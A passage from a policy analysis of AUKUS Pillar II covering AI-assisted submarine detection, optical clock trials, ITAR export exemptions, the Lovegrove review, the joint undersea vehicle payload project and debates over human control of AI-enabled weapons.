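2. The software analyses the sound and classifies it. A submarine's machinery may be audible only as a faint, steady tone among waves, whales and merchant ships.
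3. The software points out sounds that probably come from a submarine, so the operator can check those first.
4. The operator decides whether the contact is real and what to do about it, for example whether to drop more buoys to narrow down its position.

The partners want all three fleets to use one algorithm that can process sonobuoy data from all three countries. C4ISRNET reported that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained the plan in January 2024. A month earlier, the British government had announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. Teams tested newer versions against each other during Black Widow, an American exercise, in March 2025.

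The software first flew on an Australian P-8A at Talisman Sabre that July. It ran live during the flight, but the crew kept control. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the Australian air force's lead on responsible AI for the project, said, "AI is a helper, not a decider," in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

Officials say the models help crews find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. They have not published how much faster, how many submarines the software misses or how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms matter a great deal because submarines are rare. Suppose the buoys pick up 10,000 sounds, ten of them from a submarine, and the software catches nine of the ten. If it wrongly flags one percent of the rest, the operator gets about 109 alerts, nine of them real, which is much easier than checking 10,000 sounds.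 If it wrongly flags ten percent, the operator gets about 1,000 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. A crew would probably soon start to ignore the alerts in the second case, even though the software could still be faster than a human.

### Clocks for when GPS fails

A GPS receiver works out its position from the time radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error of that size makes a measured distance wrong by about 300 metres. Normally the satellite signals keep correcting the receiver's own clock. When an enemy jams the signals, or a submarine dives, the corrections stop and the clock begins to drift.

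A better clock drifts less, but the crew still needs motion sensors or signals from another source to find its position. The clock makes the measurements from these sources more reliable. It can also expose a fake GPS signal whose time is wrong, and keep radio networks synchronised. Optical clocks are promising because they keep time by the vibrations of laser light, which are tens of thousands of times faster than those of the microwaves used in older atomic clocks.

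In June and July 2025 the partners compared four Australian and four American optical clocks at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The University of Adelaide supplied two of the Australian clocks, which use ytterbium vapour, and QuantX Labs, an Adelaide company, supplied the other two, which use rubidium. Australia had paid for the work through contracts worth A$2.7 million, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *World-leading Australian quantum clocks successfully trialled under AUKUS Pillar II* (2025). The six-week trial tested the clocks under various environmental conditions, which matters because a clock on a warship must work outside a quiet laboratory.

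The University of Adelaide reported that the clocks outperformed traditional GPS-based systems, but said the detailed results were confidential for security reasons (*Quantum clocks successfully trialled in Washington D.C*, 2025), so outsiders cannot tell which clock did best or how long any of them could replace GPS. The comparison included no British clocks. Naval Today's *World’s first* (2025) reported that, in a separate test, an optical clock made by Infleqtion kept working through several dives aboard Excalibur.

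The partners also have an AUKUS Quantum Arrangement (AQuA), which AuManufacturing described as a way to speed up the delivery of quantum computing. The Australian overview lists only the clock comparison under quantum, so the public evidence is about timing rather than computing.

### Cyber

The partners have disclosed almost nothing about their cyber work. The Australian Department of Defence still lists "advanced cyber" among the six technical areas of Pillar II, but it describes no project, and its overview of trials includes no cyber exercise. The attacks in the TORVICE trial targeted signals and sensors, which makes them electronic warfare rather than cyber attacks.

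Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for the silence, since a government that publicised a weakness in an opponent's network would prompt the opponent to fix it. But the partners might be just as silent about a programme that had achieved very little, and no public information shows which explanation is right.

### Reliability and use by the forces

The trials show fairly convincingly that the three countries can connect their systems, exchange models and control one another's vehicles across an ocean, but not that the systems would work reliably in combat. The organisers chose the targets, the place and the weather window, and they published no failure rates, even for the trial designed to make the vehicles fail.

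In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they would integrate RAAIT into national programmes in 2024. In August 2024 the British government still said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". The Ministry of Defence's progress report of June 2026 listed trials, early versions of the toolbox and algorithms for the P-8, but no RAAIT software in regular service.

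The P-8 should have been the easy case, since the three countries fly the same aircraft and the software only advises the crew. When an MP asked whether the Royal Air Force had used AI on its P-8s, Pollard (2026), in *Boeing P-8*, replied that it planned to fly the joint algorithms "in the future". This reply came two and a half years after British algorithms first ran on an American patrol aircraft. Britain was meanwhile learning from data from its partners' flights.

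## Turning trials into equipment: export rules, reviews and the undersea vehicle project

For most of AUKUS's first three years, an American engineer usually needed permission from the US State Department to share a military design with a British or Australian colleague. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting arms and military knowledge, required it. The three governments have since removed much of this barrier, but they have been slower to agree on what to build.

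### What the export exemption allows

ITAR covers much more than shipping weapons. A company may need a licence to email a technical drawing or advise an ally's engineers. The controls also stay with American technology after it leaves the country. If a British firm builds a sensor from American technical data, it needs American permission to pass the sensor to an Australian firm. A joint project in which three teams exchange designs could therefore need repeated approvals.

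Congress authorised an exemption for Britain and Australia in December 2023, in the same act that approved the submarine sale. It took effect on 1 September 2024. A matching British general licence, issued that August, came into force on the same day, and Australia amended its own export law, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*. The final American rule, the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), followed on 30 December 2025. Companies may now transfer equipment, data and services without a licence if they meet four main conditions:

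- everyone involved is an authorised user;
- the transfer takes place inside the three countries;
- the item is not on the Excluded Technology List;
- the shipment is worth less than the amount at which Congress must get notice.

An American company qualifies by registering with the State Department and staying eligible for licences. A British or Australian company has to apply, sign compliance terms and pass checks by its own government and then by the American one. Authorised users can send classified material as long as it is not on the excluded list and they follow the security rules.

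The excluded list includes certain missile technology, some classified electronics and classified equipment for attacking satellites. The US State Department compared the list with licence requests for Britain and Australia and estimated that about 18 percent would be ineligible for the exemption. Officials processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. About four in five applications could therefore become unnecessary, and the wait for the rest is fairly short. But the estimate counts a request for a minor spare part as much as one for a sonar design, and the excluded fifth involves sensitive technology by definition.

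One exclusion directly affects Pillar II because it covers technical data and services for submersible craft. One commenter on the rule warned that the exclusion would disrupt both parts of AUKUS. The State Department kept it and said that such transfers still needed either a licence or an older exemption, which covers transfers made by or for the US government. Engineers working on undersea vehicles may therefore need one or the other to share some of their designs.

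The 2024 exemption applies only within the three countries, but their forces often operate elsewhere, so in the final rule the State Department also added a separate exemption for contractors who support those forces. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explained that the equipment must originally have left the United States with approval, and the contractor must be embedded with the forces or working alongside them.

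At their annual talks in December 2025, American and Australian ministers encouraged companies to use the existing licence exemptions. Senior officials exchanged letters to the same effect on 18 February 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), a factsheet written with the Pentagon, says the letters did not change the law. In them, the officials told companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications".

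A company has a sensible reason to default to a licence, because an official then decides whether the transfer is legal. A company that uses the exemption has to work out for itself whether its product is on the excluded list, and it may break American law if it gets this wrong. A letter of encouragement does not remove that risk, which is hardest on small firms without an export lawyer.

### Which companies have joined

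By about May 2025 Britain had 98 approved users and another 171 applicants waiting, while Australia had 344 approved users, according to Naval Technology. In October 2025 Samira Braund of ADS, a British trade association, told MPs that Britain had roughly 250 and Australia roughly 600, according to a transcript from Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that follows the British parliament. Australia had a head start because it could transfer companies from an approved list under an earlier defence trade treaty, which British firms had used much less.

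Braund said that some applications had taken four to six months, though she thought the wait had fallen to about a month. Matthew Evans of techUK, which represents technology companies, described a strong "cultural hesitancy" about anything involving ITAR. The problem remained in April 2026, when the Defence Committee called for more British companies, especially small ones, to use the reforms, according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026).

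Small firms also face obstacles that the exemption does not remove. Many AUKUS discussions are classified, so a company needs staff with security clearances. Andrew Kinniburgh of Make UK Defence, a manufacturers' association, told the same hearing that the Ministry of Defence now has to sponsor each clearance itself, which he called a massive bottleneck. Firms also have to pay for secure communications before they have won any work.

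Membership is a weak measure of success because a company can join and never send anything. The number of transfers under the exemption and the share involving small firms would be much more informative, but the governments mostly publish membership figures.

Large companies had fewer complaints. Babcock, which maintains British submarines, said the exemption let it work a little faster. The exemption hardly mattered to Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors, because separate treaties cover nuclear propulsion. Companies hoping for Pillar II contracts stood to gain most, but Evans told MPs that there was "very little opportunity and procurement activity" for them.

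### Too many ideas

Stephen Lovegrove, a former British national security adviser, reviewed AUKUS for the British government in late 2024. On 19 November 2025 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that "there were too many ideas in pillar 2 for my comfort" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The partners had spread their people and money across too many projects to finance any of them properly.

Lovegrove proposed concentrating on a few projects. By the time he spoke, British and Australian officials had agreed on about four proposed areas, which he could not name because they were classified. They were waiting for the Americans, who were still conducting the Pentagon review. Lovegrove thought a good project should be advanced, useful to all three countries wherever they fight, open to expertise and backed by serious resources from each, and ready for use as soon as possible. He admitted that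 few projects met these criteria.

Braund told MPs that existing national programmes had become AUKUS programmes without any dedicated Pillar II funding. A long list of projects is therefore easy to announce, since each country is only relabelling work it had already planned. A joint project also has to compete with national ones for money that their managers have no particular reason to give up.

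The British government accepted Lovegrove's recommendations but decided not to publish his report. The Defence Committee had called the delay in releasing a public version "deeply disappointing", the UK Defence Journal reported. In a written answer on 21 May 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis said that publication would breach the confidence of American and Australian contributors. He also said that the actions resulting from the recommendations were all complete or well under way. Outsiders can't check this for Pillar II because they don't know what the four areas were.

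The Committee's own report of 28 April 2026 found that Pillar II had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", and that a visit to Washington had left members in "no doubt that time was running out" for the work to keep its credibility, according to GB News' *Aukus submarine deal under threat due to UK's 'dwindling political leadership'*. The Committee wanted the three governments to agree quickly on practical projects and to shelve plans to admit more countries until Pillar II had produced results.

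Ministers had given their defence the previous December, in a further session of the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). There, Air Marshal Tim Jones cited the first launch and recovery of an uncrewed vehicle from an Astute-class submarine, in the Mediterranean that summer. He said the AI and autonomy work had produced ten contracts worth £13 million, and 124 suppliers from seven countries had joined a hypersonics framework. But he conceded that "we are not scaling these things yet".

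The contract figures support his concession more than his defence. Ten contracts worth £13 million average £1.3 million each, enough for a trial or a prototype but not to equip a force. Fred Thomas, a Labour MP, objected that even the undersea vehicles in the Talisman Sabre exercise were two separate national designs. He thought the partners had lowered their aim from building things together to making their software compatible. Jones replied that the most advanced cooperation often happens "under the bonnet", and that three countries can share what goes inside a vehicle without all buying the same one.

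The Committee has the better case on new members. Luke Pollard, the defence minister, told MPs that Canada, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea had expressed interest and could join particular projects, perhaps sharing costs. Lovegrove was neutral, but stressed how hard it already was for three countries to agree. Japan has taken part in AUKUS exercises without joining Pillar II, so waiting to admit new members need not end practical cooperation.

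### The undersea vehicle project

The three defence ministers announced the first "signature project", their term for a joint effort meant to deliver equipment, in Singapore on 30 May 2026. The British government's formal reply appeared afterwards, on 9 July, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026). The project follows Jones's idea fairly closely. Each country keeps its own uncrewed undersea vehicles, and the partners share the payloads and supporting systems.

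The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) divides the work into two phases. First, each country develops its own payloads, concentrating on a different type of effect. These payloads are interchangeable, so all three countries can fit them to their vehicles. Later, the partners will design and produce payloads jointly. They also plan shared standards and common control systems. Deliveries are to start in 2027, presumably with the national payloads from the first phase.

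To be interchangeable, a payload must fit a standard bolt pattern, draw the right voltage from the host vehicle and exchange data in a format both computers can read. Its weight and buoyancy also matter, because a vehicle that releases a heavy object becomes lighter and may rise or tilt unless it compensates. Engineers then have to show that the payload will not fire, detach or switch on by accident. If they agree on these details once, an Australian payload can go into a British vehicle without a new engineering project for each pairing.

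Lovegrove's tests give a rough way to judge the choice:

| Test | How the project fits |
|---|---|
| Advanced | Depends on the payload; a supply cache is simple, an autonomous submarine-hunting sensor is not |
| Useful to all three, anywhere | Yes; they all operate such vehicles and have seabed cables or pipelines to protect |
| Know-how from all three | Yes; each works on a different type of effect |
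| Serious resources from all three | Unclear; the fact sheet has no budget or quantities |
| Ready soon | First deliveries planned for 2027 |

The project also suits what the partners have already practised, such as handing control of a vehicle from one country to another. Its weakness is that its missions range so widely, from surveillance and mine clearance to resupply, electronic warfare and strikes, that almost any undersea payload could count towards it. Without a published list of payloads and quantities, ministers could meet the 2027 date by delivering a few modest items.

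David Nockels, the Australian official responsible for advanced capabilities, said the project would deliver something "none of us could achieve alone", according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). That describes the second phase better than the first, in which each country develops its own payloads. The early benefit is that a navy can choose a partner's payload instead of paying to develop the same thing.

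The project is meant to make it routine to pair one country's payload with another's vehicle. September's launch of an unarmed American torpedo from Excalibur, a British vehicle, was an early example, but it involved only one weapon and one vehicle. A stronger test would be to move the same payload between vehicles from all three countries with little or no modification.

### Two proposals for what should follow

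If officials follow Lovegrove's advice, they have room for only a few more projects. In January 2026, *Impact and effort*, a paper from the United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, offered a list based on three military problems and technology that is nearly ready.

The first problem is that China can field more ships and missiles than the allies can easily match. The centre proposed a three-country version of Replicator, an American programme to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. Some production would move to Britain and Australia, so that a war or shortage in one country would not stop supply. The second problem is commanding forces under attack. The partners would connect their exercises to the Joint Fires Network, an American system that uses AI to combine battlefield data and help commanders choose targets. The third is supplying forces while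 an enemy attacks ports and transport. The centre wanted this to be the theme of the next AUKUS competition for companies.

*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, a December 2026 brief by Bryce Barros for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), proposes a method for deciding when new experiments are justified. The partners would first agree on a military problem and on what a solution must achieve. They would then check whether equipment they already own or plan to buy, different tactics or better links between their forces would be enough. They would run new experiments only to fill the remaining gap. Barros would judge the results by how well they meet the agreed requirement and by the time between agreeing on the need and first putting equipment into service.

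Both start from military problems, but the Studies Centre had decided in advance to look for answers in AI and autonomy. Barros's method could lead to a cheaper answer that needs no new technology. To keep a remote base supplied, for example, the centre would look to predictive software and uncrewed transport, while Barros would first ask whether storing more fuel there would be enough. His approach guards better against buying technology for its own sake, but the centre's is more useful to a minister who needs candidates now. Its drone proposal would also at least produce something people could count.

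Barros's clock would also need a firm starting point. A delivery in 2027 would come seven to nineteen months after the announcement of the undersea project, which is quick for military equipment. But joint work on autonomous undersea vehicles had been an official aim since April 2022, about five years before such a delivery.

### Objections to AI in the payloads

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, thinks the partners could move too fast in another sense. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, he welcomed the undersea project but raised four objections to its use of AI.

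He worries most about escalation. A vehicle that misreads a signal could provoke another vessel before a human can step in, and the governments involved might not know whether the incident was an attack, an accident or a software fault. The partners also have unequal data, because some is classified or shared with only one ally, so two vehicles could respond differently to the same sound. The three countries test and certify autonomous software in different ways, and developers may update a model faster than testers can check it. Finally, Australia has no explicit doctrine on when a human must be able to intervene.

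Mako describes the payloads as AI-enabled, a term that does not appear in the British fact sheet. His objections are much stronger for a torpedo or mine that picks its own target, which could start a war, than for a supply cache that opens on command, which poses little danger.

Loss of contact is probably a more serious danger underwater than speed, because most vehicles there are slow and the operators of a submerged one might learn of a mistake hours later. That makes Mako's practical proposals more persuasive than his emphasis on machine speed. He wants the partners to agree on when a vehicle may act without supervision and to set up channels for communicating quickly during incidents. He also wants Australia to test how systems handle poor communications and ambiguous contacts, and to have independent reviewers assess high-risk systems before they enter service.

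National policies already cover some of this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before use. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Australia told a United Nations meeting in 2019 that it controls autonomous weapons through successive steps, from design and legal review to training and rules of engagement.

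Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain and Australia to check whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews as well. An AUKUS torpedo with AI would therefore need a legal review in every country that adopted it.

These policies do not settle the hardest undersea case. "Appropriate" judgement might require a commander to approve each attack, or it might allow a commander to set an area and a type of target before launch, then lose contact for a week. Legal reviewers ask whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, but a lawful weapon can still cause a crisis. A sensor may not undergo weapons review at all, although a false report from one could lead to the kind of clash that Mako fears.

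The partners would also need a common rule on how much a model can change before someone must test it again. In the AUKUS trials, engineers retrained models during a mission, but a legal review or safety certificate applies only to the version that the reviewers examined. Britain and the United States have had a separate AI partnership since September 2026. If they settle testing methods between themselves, Australia may have to choose between adopting those methods and certifying the same payload twice.

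Interchangeable equipment makes policy differences between the three governments harder to avoid. An Australian operator could one day control a British vehicle carrying an American weapon. The governments would have to decide beforehand whose limits on autonomy apply and which commander can call off an attack.
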